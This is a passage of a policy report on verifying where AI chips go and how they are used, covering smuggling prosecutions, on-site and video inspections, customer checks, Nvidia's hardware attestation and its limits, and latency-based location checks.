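In December 2025 American prosecutors announced "Operation Gatekeeper", an investigation into smuggled H100s and H200s. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of these chips. They falsified shipping papers to misdescribe the goods and their recipients.

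The Wire China reports that prosecutors also charged two other men, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, who have pleaded not guilty. In the complaint against Gong, prosecutors allege that straw purchasers and intermediaries obtained Nvidia chips by falsely claiming that the customers were in the United States or in countries where exports needed no licence. They allege that workers at several American warehouses then replaced the Nvidia labels with ones bearing the name "SANDKYAN", a company that did not exist, and that the export papers listed the goods as generic computer parts.

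If the allegation is true, the labels matched the paperwork, so a customs officer who compared them would have found nothing wrong. The original serial numbers could have exposed the mismatch between the goods and their labels, but only to someone who opened the goods, found a number the smugglers had not removed, and had access to Nvidia's sales records.

Yuan allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the mislabelled chips for a logistics company in Hong Kong, and agreed to tell them not to say that the goods were going to China. He also allegedly discussed a false story to persuade the authorities to release detained equipment. The inspection that prosecutors describe served the smugglers, since a logistics company that handles illicit goods has its own reasons to check that the chips are real.

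### The dummy servers

In March 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang and Ting-Wei Sun with conspiring to divert American-made servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, which the indictment calls Company-1. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The defendants and Company-1's executives allegedly prepared false records that showed it as the final user, while a logistics firm repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them on to China. Prosecutors say servers worth at least $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

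The manufacturer is not a defendant, and prosecutors don't name it. Supermicro confirmed in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that all three defendants were associated with it. Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice-president.

The case matters for verification because people did inspect the goods. In August 2025 the manufacturer's compliance team visited the places where Company-1 was supposedly storing its servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled them with non-working replicas and that the real servers were already in China. The team recorded 2,107 servers, which would have held nearly 17,000 chips at eight each, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). One auditor was allegedly staying with a buyer elsewhere at the time.

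The U.S. Commerce Department then sent an inspector in December 2025. Before the inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly removed and attached labels and serial-number stickers on the replicas and their boxes. Surveillance cameras filmed them. Prosecutors also allege that Sun posed as an assistant at the buyer's law firm while answering the inspector's questions. The prosecutors did not say in their announcement whether the stickers came from the real servers or were copies. Either way, an inspector who compared the stickers with the sales records might have found a match.

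Counting cases and reading stickers were the wrong tests for this kind of fraud. Dummy servers cannot run programs, so an inspector could probably have exposed the fraud by choosing a few servers and switching them on. This takes longer than walking through a warehouse, and stored servers may lack suitable power or cooling, but these difficulties are small compared with one customer's $2.5 billion of purchases.

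Sun pleaded guilty in late 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Liaw pleaded not guilty in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026), and EconoTimes reports that Chang remains at large. The indictment's allegations against Liaw and Chang are still unproven.

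### Physical and video inspections

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compares checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but so labour-intensive and costly that officials should reserve them for high-risk exports. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has little money and outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar thinks it would still need more.

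The dummy-server case suggests that whether an inspection is "effective" depends heavily on what the inspectors do on site. Scher and Thiergart describe more thorough visits for a treaty, in which inspectors would count the chips in each declared data centre and install security cameras to make sure that none were removed afterwards. These visits need no new technology and could start at once, but the inspected state would have to let foreigners into its most valuable computing sites. Because many small sites can now train a model together, Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to visit even relatively small ones.

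Cameras can record what happens between inspectors' visits. In the December 2025 case, they allegedly recorded the preparations that the inspector never saw. They work only if the verifier controls them or can trust the recordings, and a single camera at the door can't show whether a technician is carrying out a faulty board or a good one.

A video inspection costs less than a physical visit. It works better if the auditor directs the walk, telling someone on site which aisle to enter and which server to open. Avellar warns that a video tour is easier to stage than a visit, and that the company could use AI to generate a false video feed. The auditor could rule out an old recording by asking the guide to hold a new random number beside a server, as in the one-time challenges described earlier, but this would not expose a warehouse of dummies. Avellar suggests using cheap remote checks for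 most chips and visiting when something looks wrong.

### Checking the customer

Exporters can also investigate buyers before shipping. Avellar describes enhanced "know your customer" checks, in which an exporter uses specialised software to search company filings for hidden owners and links to restricted organisations. The exporter can also check whether a customer's stated use for the chips fits its known business.

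Some of the alleged front companies should have failed even simple versions of these checks, such as a seller asking why the buyer wanted data-centre chips. KEDT (2025) quotes the US attorney in the Houston case as saying that Hao Global was a shell with "virtually no assets or resources", yet it was involved in shipments worth at least $160 million. In another case, announced in November 2025, prosecutors charged four people with smuggling hundreds of Nvidia chips through Janford Realtor. According to EconoTimes, prosecutors say this supposed estate agency had never completed a property deal.

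More careful smugglers will use more convincing companies. Company-1 had the executives, warehouses and demand for servers that a real cloud business might have. Erich Grunewald, also of IAPS, told Transformer (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*) that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor in a country where the chips arrived legally, such as Malaysia. Workers relabel the chips and send them on to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000, the size of the cluster in the running example.

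Avellar points out that the checks verify a buyer before export and cannot monitor what happens afterwards. Ansari objects to identity checks by cloud providers because a customer whom one provider rejects can divide the work among others. Chip buyers can likewise spread their orders among sellers, unless the sellers share what they know.

Licences let officials make their own check. EconoTimes reports that shipments in one Los Angeles case left the United States with apparently valid papers for Malaysia or Singapore, and exports to those countries needed no licence at the time. *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (Uko, 2026) reports that the authorities arrested a Californian technology executive in October 2026 over $300 million worth of Nvidia servers, which they say also passed through those two countries on false paperwork. In November the Commerce Department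 announced that exports of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require licences unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. That exception may be a problem, since Hao Global was a Houston company.

### Outside auditors

Avellar sees the bureau, the exporter and an independent auditor as the three possible inspectors. The bureau has legal powers but too few staff. The exporter knows its products and has people to send, but it risks losing a customer if they find a problem. In the dummy-server case, the exporter's compliance team allegedly missed a fraud that some of the exporter's own people had arranged.

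Independent auditors could inspect many more sites without a matching increase in government staff. The bureau would accredit them and could make an audit a condition of an export. No accreditation system exists at present, but Aarne and Grunewald have proposed one in detail in a separate IAPS report.

The reliability of the audits would depend heavily on who chose and paid the auditors. A firm that the exporter hires and can replace has a reason to be quick and uncritical, a familiar problem in financial auditing. The bureau could assign auditors at random, repeat some of their inspections itself, and withdraw accreditation from those who miss too much. These measures would make each export more expensive, and an auditor who only counts boxes would do no better than the team that counted 2,107 servers.

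Avellar requires only that a check make evasion more expensive, not impossible. That standard seems right. Thousands of replicas, a rented warehouse and people to prepare the replicas cost money, and they left evidence that prosecutors could use. This is reassuring for export control, where the main opponents are smugglers who need to make a profit. But a state that wanted to hide a training run might consider the same costs trivial.

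### What a match proves

Suppose the developer in the running example passes every check in this section. Its 10,000 serial numbers match the manufacturer's records, the registry names it as the owner, and inspectors on a surprise visit find 300 randomly chosen chips in place and working. The verifier can then be fairly confident about who owns the chips and what type they are, and has good evidence that nearly all of them were at the site that day.

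The declaration covered 60 days, but one visit can only show where the chips are that day. If the run has already ended, the visit can't show where they were during it. Seals, cameras and repeated inspections would provide evidence over a longer period, but they would cost more.

These checks don't show what the chips were computing, because a chip keeps the same serial number and owner whatever it runs. They also don't rule out that the developer rented more chips elsewhere. The registry would list those under the cloud company's name, so the verifier would have to ask that company who was using them during the 60 days.

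## Attestation by keys built into the chip

Each Nvidia data-centre chip since the Hopper generation contains its own secret signing key, the *device key*. The chip can use this key to sign an *attestation report*, a message containing its identity and the condition of its firmware. Attestation is the procedure for requesting and checking this report. It can give an inspector an identifier that the owner's software can't change undetected.

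Nvidia designed attestation for customers such as a hospital that rents chips in the cloud and wants to know that the chips are genuine and that the cloud company can't read its patients' records. Several of attestation's weaknesses as evidence appear when the customer is the suspect.

### From the factory to the verdict

According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fuses a private signing key into each chip at manufacture and never exposes it to software, firmware or the host computer. A chain of certificates, each used to verify the next, runs from NVIDIA's root certificate to the certificate for the matching public key, so a verifier who trusts the root can check any chip.

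When the server starts, the chip loads its firmware. It runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and the hardware then blocks any change to that firmware until the next reset (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). The attestation report depends on this protection, called *secure boot*, because the firmware helps produce the report.

A developer outlined most of the remaining steps in *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a thread on Nvidia's forum:

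1. The verifier sends the server a new random number as a challenge.
2. The server's driver, the software that controls the chip, passes the number to a small control processor inside the chip.
3. That processor collects the *measurements*, which are hashes of the chip's firmware and settings, adds the random number and signs everything.
4. The verifier follows the chip's certificate up the chain to Nvidia's root and asks whether Nvidia has revoked any certificate on the way.
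5. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the random number is the one it sent.
6. The verifier compares the measurements with Nvidia's reference values for the same versions of the firmware and driver.
7. If everything agrees, the chip passes.

The driver, which runs on the owner's computer, only relays reports. It can lose or delay one, but it can't alter one undetected without the device key. The revocation request includes its own random number, so nobody can answer it with a response recorded before the revocation. Nvidia publishes the reference values online in signed files. The IETF, an internet standards body, lists examples on its wiki, with separate files for particular versions of GPU drivers, GPU firmware, network cards and switches.

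A verifier can leave the last four steps to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a signed result. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, says that attestation has no effect on security if the verifier only stores the reports and nothing depends on the result.

### What the report contains

Intel (2026) publishes a sample result for a server with Blackwell chips. The table below simplifies the entry for one chip and explains its fields, drawing on the definitions in NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*.

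| Field | Sample value | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | dfd20f0d… | The chip answered this challenge, not an earlier one |
| Hardware model | GB100 | The design of the chip |
| Unique identifier | 83726109… | Which individual chip answered |
| Certificate | Valid, not revoked | Nvidia vouched for this chip's key and has not withdrawn its word |
| Signature | Verified | The device key signed the report, and nobody has altered it since |
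| Firmware version | 97.00.D9.00.35 | Which reference values apply to the firmware |
| Driver version | 590.48.01 | Which reference values apply to the driver |
| Measurements | Success | Firmware and settings match Nvidia's reference values |
| Secure boot | On | The chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed |
| Debugging | Disabled | The chip's engineering access is closed |
| Overall result | True | Every chip in the request passed |

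The hardware model seems to identify the silicon design rather than the exact product. The sample lists it as GB100, whereas Intel lists the product it supports as the B200. The H100 and H800 share a die design, so if Hopper reports follow the same practice, this field could not have shown which of the two DeepSeek used. The firmware version might help, since NVIDIA (2025) gives different minimum versions for the H100, H800 and H20 in its release notes. Asking Nvidia which product it sold under that unique identifier would be the surest method.

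In Intel's sample, the certificates for the reference values expire in 2027, but the chip's own certificate expires on the last day of the year 9999, so in practice it will never lapse. If someone copies a device key, reports signed with it remain valid until Nvidia finds out and revokes the certificate. The cryptography may also become outdated before the certificate expires. Ansari reports a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that when a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

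### Which of the five claims it supports

Suppose the verifier challenges all 10,000 chips in the running example and receives 10,000 valid reports with different identifiers. If the device keys are safe, this is strong evidence of the chips' type and identity, much better than a list of serial numbers. It also gives a reliable count, because a chip with one key can't pass for two. The dummy servers in the 2026 smuggling case would have failed this check immediately, because a replica with a copied sticker has no key to sign with.

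The attestation report doesn't show where the chip is. It contains no location, and a chip in another country can receive the random number and reply over the internet in a fraction of a second. Timing the replies, or using a monitoring service such as Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, might provide evidence of the chip's location.

Attestation also does not show what a chip was used for. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, when a job starts, so a chip that passed on the first day of a 60-day period could have spent the other 59 days serving a chatbot. NVIDIA recommends regular attestation in its release notes. Daily reports would show that the chips were still running and still had approved firmware, but not what they were computing, because the firmware is the same whether a chip is training a model or simulating the weather.

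Completeness is out of reach for the usual reason. Ten thousand perfect reports are compatible with another 5,000 chips that nobody challenged.

### The host processor's part

Intel states that a GPU alone is not a complete *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of a processor that shields code and data from the machine's owner and can attest to what it runs. In Nvidia's main design, the server's central processor supplies the rest. This processor must be an Intel or AMD model that can run a *confidential virtual machine*, a software-defined computer whose memory the physical server's operator can't read.

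Nertney and Mandakolathur describe how the confidential virtual machine connects to the GPU. The GPU's driver runs inside the virtual machine and agrees on a secret session key with the GPU's firmware. From then on, data passes between the processor and GPU only in encrypted form. On older systems, the encrypted data goes through a shared area of ordinary memory. Blackwell chips can instead encrypt the connection directly if the central processor supports this. When the job ends, the system clears the GPU's state before it closes the virtual machine.

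Programs can run on the GPU only after attestation succeeds, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. However, users can also set the "ready" signal by hand, according to Nvidia's release notes. This is harmless when attestation is for the user's own benefit, but a regulator can't rely on the attestation requirement to stop a developer under investigation from training on unattested chips.

Intel runs a service that verifies the central processor's report, forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia and returns a single signed result containing both. The processor's report could be useful to a verifier because it covers the virtual machine, which might contain an agreed training program. Ansari suggests that a developer could in principle prove that a run stayed under a computing threshold, or did not use a prohibited dataset, while keeping the model secret. But Ansari also cites an assessment by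 Heim and colleagues that such detailed checks were not yet possible without looking at the customer's code or data. Signed training logs and purpose-built security hardware are attempts to make them possible without that access.

Confidential mode would also slow a developer's chips. NVIDIA claims "up to 98%" of normal performance. In its own tests on B300 chips, output fell by 1 to 7.5 per cent. Those tests measured a finished model answering requests, so they don't show how much the mode would slow training. The full mode also switches off the chip's performance counters, because they could reveal something about the customer's work. A verifier might have wanted to use those counters to learn about that work.

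### How many chips can attest together

Nvidia's own documents show that its confidential computing works on more than one GPU at a time. Intel's documentation of June 2026 also lists multi-GPU attestation for both the H100 and the B200. Both contradict Ansari, who wrote in April 2026 that Nvidia's version did not yet support work spread across several GPUs.

Ansari relied on an earlier paper by Petrie and colleagues for the statement, which was already out of date for the H100. Nvidia's release notes of August 2025 describe a mode that assigns eight Hopper chips and the four switches between them to one confidential virtual machine. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms* lists the H100 in both single-GPU and multi-GPU form.

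Nertney and Mandakolathur described an eight-chip mode for Blackwell in August 2025, but that month's release notes listed a temporary limit of one B200 per virtual machine. The software evidently did not support the mode yet. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on Nvidia's forum, a respondent promised the feature for a later release, and a user then confirmed that eight B200s were working with driver version 590. Intel's sample also shows a 590-series driver. By July 2026 Nvidia was advertising the eight-chip mode for both the B200 and the B300.

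The newest systems go further. NVIDIA describes its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 central processors.

| Hardware | Largest protected group | Links between the GPUs | Groups needed for 10,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | 8 | Not encrypted | 1,250 |
| B200, B300 | 8 | Encrypted | 1,250 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | Inside the protected domain | 139 |

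Ansari's broader objection still holds after the correction. Large training runs use thousands of chips, and even the newest protected group can't extend beyond one rack. The verifier in the running example would have to collect reports from 1,250 servers, and Intel's service accepts no more than eight GPUs in a request. Collecting the reports is easy to automate, but 1,250 good reports don't show that the servers were all working on the same model.

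The connections between servers are another difficulty. Nvidia's release notes of August 2025 list GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card move data straight into a GPU's memory, as incompatible with confidential mode. Large clusters depend on such fast transfers, so training on 10,000 H100s in confidential mode would probably have been considerably slower at that time. The network equipment can attest to itself, though. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of the company's network cards and its latest switch chip.

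The number of false alarms also grows with the number of chips. If one report in 1,000 failed because of a software bug (an assumed rate), daily checks on 10,000 chips would produce ten false failures a day and 600 over the 60-day run. Someone would have to investigate each failure or start ignoring them. The Trusted Computing Group warns that a wrong result could lead to the rejection of hardware worth millions, and that supercomputers with thousands of Google's TPUs need nearly every part in working order. Difficulties with validating attestation seem to be common. VentureBeat cites a survey by the Confidential Computing Consortium and the research firm IDC in which 84 per cent of respondents had them.

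### Tying a report to the machine at work

A valid report proves that a particular chip signed it. The verifier usually also wants to know, for example, that this chip is inside the server being inspected, or that it is one of the chips training the model. A genuine reply can come from a different chip, which is called a *relay*. Sending a new random number with each challenge doesn't prevent this, because the other chip can answer the new challenge too.

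Combining the reports from a server's central processor and GPU shows that both are genuine, but not necessarily that they are working together. Intel collects the two reports independently, and its design allows the GPU to be in another server. The encrypted session between the two can show that they are working together if the software in the virtual machine accepts reports only from the GPU at the other end of that session. The verifier has to know that the software does this, and when the developer has written the software, somebody independent needs to examine it.

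The evidence is better for chips inside a single server. Nvidia's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* checks that all the GPUs and switches are in the right mode and connected as expected. The latest version of Nvidia's attestation report can also list the unique connections between a GPU and its switches. If eight reports name the same switches, the eight chips are very likely in the same server.

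O'Gara and colleagues suggest doing something similar for whole clusters by encrypting the connections between chips and other network parts, which could let a verifier confirm which chips were linked for a training run. This would come much closer to showing which chips were used, because a chip that was not connected to the others could hardly have taken part. It would not show what the connected chips were computing.

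Nvidia's new "Confidential Bare Metal" option may make the problem worse for verifiers. It removes the virtual machine and gives one tenant control of the whole server and its software. According to Nvidia's documentation, the infrastructure owner stays outside the trusted boundary, while the tenant's administrators and host software "remain trusted". An AI company that fears the owner of its data centre has good reason to want this, but that company may be the one a verifier is trying to check. Super Protocol (2026), a vendor of confidential computing, reports that Nvidia announced the option for its existing Grace Blackwell systems on 21 October 2026, and that tenants have to build and secure the software themselves.

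To use such systems, a verifier could require an agreed software image whose measurement an independent party had approved. That would restore some of the protection, but the developer would give up some of the control that made bare metal attractive.

### Physical access

Nertney and Mandakolathur say that Nvidia's confidential mode should resist software attacks, replays of old messages, attempts to restore older software, and "basic" physical attacks, such as a device that listens to the traffic between processor and GPU. They put "sophisticated physical attacks" outside the threat model. That exclusion is sensible for a cloud company whose guards keep attackers away from the hardware, but in the running example the developer employs the guards, so they wouldn't stop it from attacking the chips itself.

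In October 2025, university researchers reported in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server could compromise the attestation keys of widely used trusted execution environments. Ansari writes that researchers also repeatedly broke Intel's older SGX system, and concludes that the gap between commercial attestation and attestation that could withstand a state with physical possession of the hardware is still substantial, though narrowing.

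The harm from a stolen key depends on which key it is. A thief with one GPU's key can forge reports only from that GPU, so faking a large cluster would take thousands of thefts. The verifier might also notice the same GPU identity in use in two places at once. A central processor's key is more dangerous because a thief could use it to attest to software that the processor never ran, and Intel says that trust in the GPU's protected environment depends on trust in the processor's. The theft of one of Nvidia's certificate-signing keys would be the worst case, because the thief could certify chips that don't exist.

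The verifier can reduce the risk to the chips' keys by limiting undisturbed access to the servers. The seals and cameras that inspectors use to keep count of chips would also work for this.

### Dependence on the maker

Nearly every step of the procedure depends on Nvidia. The company installs and certifies the device key, publishes the reference values, keeps the list of revoked certificates and often decides whether the GPU passes. Intel offers a version in which a local program examines the GPU's report, but this program still gets the reference values and revocation status from Nvidia. Intel also warns that an ordinary combined check produces no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable.

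A commercial customer can try again later when the service is down. In a treaty, the same dependence would mean that a fault at a company in one member country, or an order from that country's government, could interrupt inspections everywhere. The parties could keep their own copies of the certificates and reference values, which would let them check signatures and measurements during an interruption, but they would not learn about newly revoked keys until the service returned.

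Even a perfect match shows only that the chip runs the firmware Nvidia published, not that the firmware is trustworthy. It is also hard for outsiders to tell exactly what a match covers, which is what the developer who started the forum thread about the procedure was asking. The Trusted Computing Group similarly points out that if a state compels a cloud provider to install compromised software, the software's hash will still match, so it gives the customer no reassurance.

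The group suggests two remedies. A trusted auditor could examine the software once on behalf of all customers, or the company could publish every version and record it in a log that nobody can alter afterwards. The log stops the company from quietly installing a special version for one customer, though it doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the software. Both remedies would suit AI chip firmware if Nvidia agreed to show it to outsiders.

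The device key is harder to check. Nvidia says the key never leaves the chip, but this assurance covers only the chip in use. A foreign government might also wonder whether somebody kept a copy of the key at the factory. An attestation report can't rule that out, because a report signed with the copy would look exactly like one signed by the chip.

Whether a verifier would trust keys held by the chip maker depends on who the verifier is. An American export-control officer already relies on Nvidia's sales records and might accept its keys too. The Chinese government would probably not accept an American company's signature as proof of what an American developer had done.

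### Other makers' chips

Of the trusted execution environments Ansari compares, only Nvidia's is on an AI accelerator. Those from Intel, AMD and Arm are on central processors. A verifier can't assume that a cluster of AMD, Google or Huawei accelerators could be checked by the same procedure as Nvidia's. The maker would have to confirm that every accelerator has its own certified key, and to give outsiders the reference values and revocation list.

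AMD supplies the central processor in Nvidia's system. A report from an AMD processor identifies that processor and the virtual machine running on it, but not the accelerators in the same server, so it isn't evidence about AMD's own accelerators, such as the MI300X that came up in the DeepSeek dispute. VentureBeat reports that AMD takes a different approach from Nvidia with its Helios rack, which it built to a specification from Meta. Such a specification helps parts from different companies fit together, but it doesn't give an accelerator a certified key.

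The main difficulty with Google's TPUs is that Google itself would be signing the reports. The Trusted Computing Group points out that customers gain some protection when the chip maker and the cloud operator are separate companies, because the two are less likely to collude. Google designs its TPUs, runs them in its own data centres and trains its own models on them. A signed report about one of those models could still catch internal mistakes, but it would give anyone who suspected Google little more assurance than Google's word. A report about another developer's model, trained on rented TPUs, would be worth considerably more.

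Huawei would be in the same position as Nvidia, with the countries reversed. If DeepSeek trains its V5 model on Ascend chips, as reported, and the chips can sign attestation reports, those reports would be much better evidence than a press statement. But an American verifier would have to accept Huawei's root certificate and its account of which keys it had revoked.

### Checking the manufacturer

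If neither side trusts the other's chip makers, they could check how the chips are made. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, survey ways to do this. They consider attacks at every stage from design to fabrication and conclude that no existing countermeasure is enough by itself. They therefore recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips whose compromise would do the most damage.

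Chip makers guard their designs and processes closely, which is a serious obstacle. Ilhan and colleagues propose neutral third-party authorities and ways to share manufacturing data confidentially. They hope trust in hardware could then rest on measurements, and that even rival states might accept the results.

For device keys, such an authority would have two main jobs. The first would be to watch each chip receive its key, or confirm that the chip generates the key internally so that the factory never has it. The second would be to compare randomly chosen finished chips with the approved design. Ansari mentions an auditing framework whose highest level includes destructive tests on hardware samples, but the framework's proposers say this level is not yet feasible.

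Open designs could make part of the work easier because anyone, including a rival state, can study them for hidden functions without the maker's permission. Ansari notes that Petrie and colleagues recommend open-source security circuits, such as OpenTitan and Caliptra, for the purpose-built hardware they propose. Somebody would still have to check that the factory followed the design and added nothing.

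These measures would apply only to future chips. Nvidia has already made the H100s in the running example, so a neutral authority can no longer watch it install their keys. A verifier that doesn't trust Nvidia would have to inspect those chips directly or find an identifier that doesn't depend on Nvidia, perhaps in the small physical differences between chips.

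## Checking where chips are

A chip's device key can show which chip answered a challenge, but not where that chip is. Timing the answer can limit how far away the chip is, because signals take time to travel. A chip that answers very quickly can't be far from the computer that sent the challenge.

American interest in this method comes mostly from export control, where it could supplement inspections. An inspector can visit a site a few times a year at most, but a computer can send a chip a signal and time its reply every hour.

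### From a delay to a distance

The verifier needs a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back, and the server stops the clock.

Light travels through ordinary glass fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and come back, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip no farther away than:

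d = t/2 × 200,000 km

Each millisecond a chip takes to reply adds 100 km to its maximum possible distance from the server. A reply after 0.79 milliseconds puts the chip within 79 km, and a reply after 20 milliseconds puts it within 2,000 km.

A radius of 79 km is enough to tell most large cities apart. A radius of 2,000 km is much less precise but may still satisfy an export-control officer. A circle of that size around Singapore covers all of Malaysia but only the southern tip of Hainan island in China. A chip that responds to a Singapore server in 20 milliseconds must be inside that circle, so it can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away.

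That conclusion assumes the signal travels through ordinary fibre. Radio signals and light in newer hollow fibres travel at nearly 300,000 kilometres a second. At that speed, the 20-millisecond circle grows to 3,000 km and includes Shenzhen. A smuggler is unlikely to build a private link across the South China Sea, but a verifier who suspects a state should probably use the higher speed.

The chip has to return the random number, so it can't reply before the challenge arrives. Without the number, the owner could make a chip seem close by sending the reply early.

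The time the chip takes to sign also counts as distance. If signing takes 10 milliseconds, the radius grows by 1,000 km. The verifier could subtract the usual signing time, but a chip that signed faster than usual would then seem closer than it was. In a better design, the chip sends a quick reply that only it could have produced, then signs a record of the exchange.

### Why several servers help and slow replies don't

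One server can limit the chip's distance but not its direction. Suppose two landmark servers are 1,000 km apart, and the chip answers one in 7 milliseconds and the other in 5. The chip must be within 700 km of the first and 500 km of the second, and these two circles overlap in an area 200 km wide and about 650 km long. A third server off to one side would reduce this area further.

The owner can delay a reply, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. If the owner adds 3 milliseconds to both replies, the circles grow to 1,000 km and 800 km, and the overlap becomes 800 km wide but still contains the chip's true position. Added delay can therefore make a false location look possible, but can't rule out the true one.

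A slow reply proves little about where a chip is. Suppose a chip declared to be in Kuala Lumpur is actually in Shenzhen, and takes 60 milliseconds to answer every server in Southeast Asia. Those replies show only that the chip is within 6,000 km of each server, which is true of both cities. If the verifier checked only whether the replies were consistent with Kuala Lumpur, the chip would pass. The verifier should require a fast reply from a server near the declared site and treat a slow one as no evidence either way, since slow replies often have innocent causes, such as congestion or an indirect cable route.

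### The 2024 design

Brass and Aarne worked out an early version of this scheme for AI chips in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (IAPS, 2024) and compared it with two more familiar methods. GPS can place a device within 3 to 100 metres, but anyone can fake its signals with about $200 of equipment, and the signals may not reach inside a data centre. Mobile-phone masts and wifi routers can place a device within about 50 to 500 metres in a city, but the chip would need at least an antenna, and the method relies on insecure infrastructure.

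Timed replies are much less precise, with an accuracy of 10 to 1,000 km. Brass and Aarne preferred them because they are harder to fake and probably need no new hardware. They estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. That is very little compared with the value of the chips, although investigating the chips the system flagged would presumably cost much more.

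They also distinguished between finding a chip anywhere in the world, which still had unsolved problems, and showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. They recommended adopting the second use as soon as possible. An export-control officer often needs only to know that a chip is outside a forbidden country, but the verifier in the running example has to confirm that 10,000 chips are at one particular site. That requires a landmark server close to the site or inside it.

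IAPS also warned about dark fibre, which is spare cable that someone can use privately. To be more precise, some location systems estimate how much slower than light ordinary internet traffic travels, then use this to convert each delay into a likely distance. A private cable avoids the usual congestion and routing, so a chip connected to one would seem closer than it was. A verifier could still rely on the speed of light alone to limit how far away the chip could be, but would have to accept larger circles of possible locations.

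An internet address is weaker evidence than any of these measurements. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips at addresses that databases place in China, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*. Lava cautioned that someone could have routed the traffic through China while the chips were elsewhere.

### Tests on real chips

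Timed location checks have worked on Nvidia's H100s, the chips in the running example. Transformer reports a successful demonstration for AI security purposes and existing commercial uses of similar technology. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) cites H100 demonstrations as a reason to adopt the method widely. These demonstrations are good evidence that chips already in service can support the checks, but they don't establish whether the method would withstand an owner who wanted to defeat it.

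Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, rented GPUs from cloud providers as ordinary customers and used public internet servers as landmarks. For each machine, they calculated the circles and checked whether the declared site, and each of a set of false sites, fell inside all of them.

| Rented machine | Landmarks that gave a result | Smallest circle (radius) | False sites rejected |
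|---|---|---|---|
| GPU in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | 9 |
| B200 | 169, one later discarded | 79 km | 11 of 11 |
| V100 | 167 | 298 km | 11 of 11 |

In the Sofia test, the fastest reply implied a round trip of about 32 milliseconds, so the test could place the machine only within a very large region. It excluded Tokyo, New York and Mumbai but not Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay report that it excluded 9 of 11 false sites, but their list contains only ten false sites and the true one, so the correct count seems to be 9 of 10. They ruled out Reykjavik with other clues, such as which company ran the network.

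The B200 test used RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices with published positions. The nearest device recorded a round trip of 0.79 milliseconds, which gives the 79 km circle in the example above. Together the devices placed the chip within 44 km of its declared data centre. The V100 test placed its chip only within 270 km of its declared site, because the nearest reliable landmark was farther away.

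One nearby landmark is evidently more useful than dozens of distant ones. The perfect scores are less impressive if the false sites were spread around the world, as they were in the Sofia test, because a 79 km circle excludes every city on another continent. It would have been harder to reject a false site 100 km away, or one just across a border.

Alpay and Alpay discarded one of the 169 devices because it reported a reply in under a millisecond despite being registered far away. Its registered position was probably wrong. In a real check, such an error could make a smuggled chip appear to be where it should be. They could detect the error by comparison with the other 168 devices, but a verifier relying on a single server near the site would need to be sure of that server's position.

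Nobody tried to cheat in these tests. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that an owner with physical control of a machine could switch it off or refuse to run the test.

### Comparing the cost with inspections

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a study of location checks in 2026. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors. The study covered physical, video and mail-in inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, including timed replies (which CSET calls ping-based location verification).

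A method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timed replies met all four standards. The other methods, including GPS and inventory software, weren't secure enough, and some also failed on other grounds.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. In every scenario, timed replies found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections.

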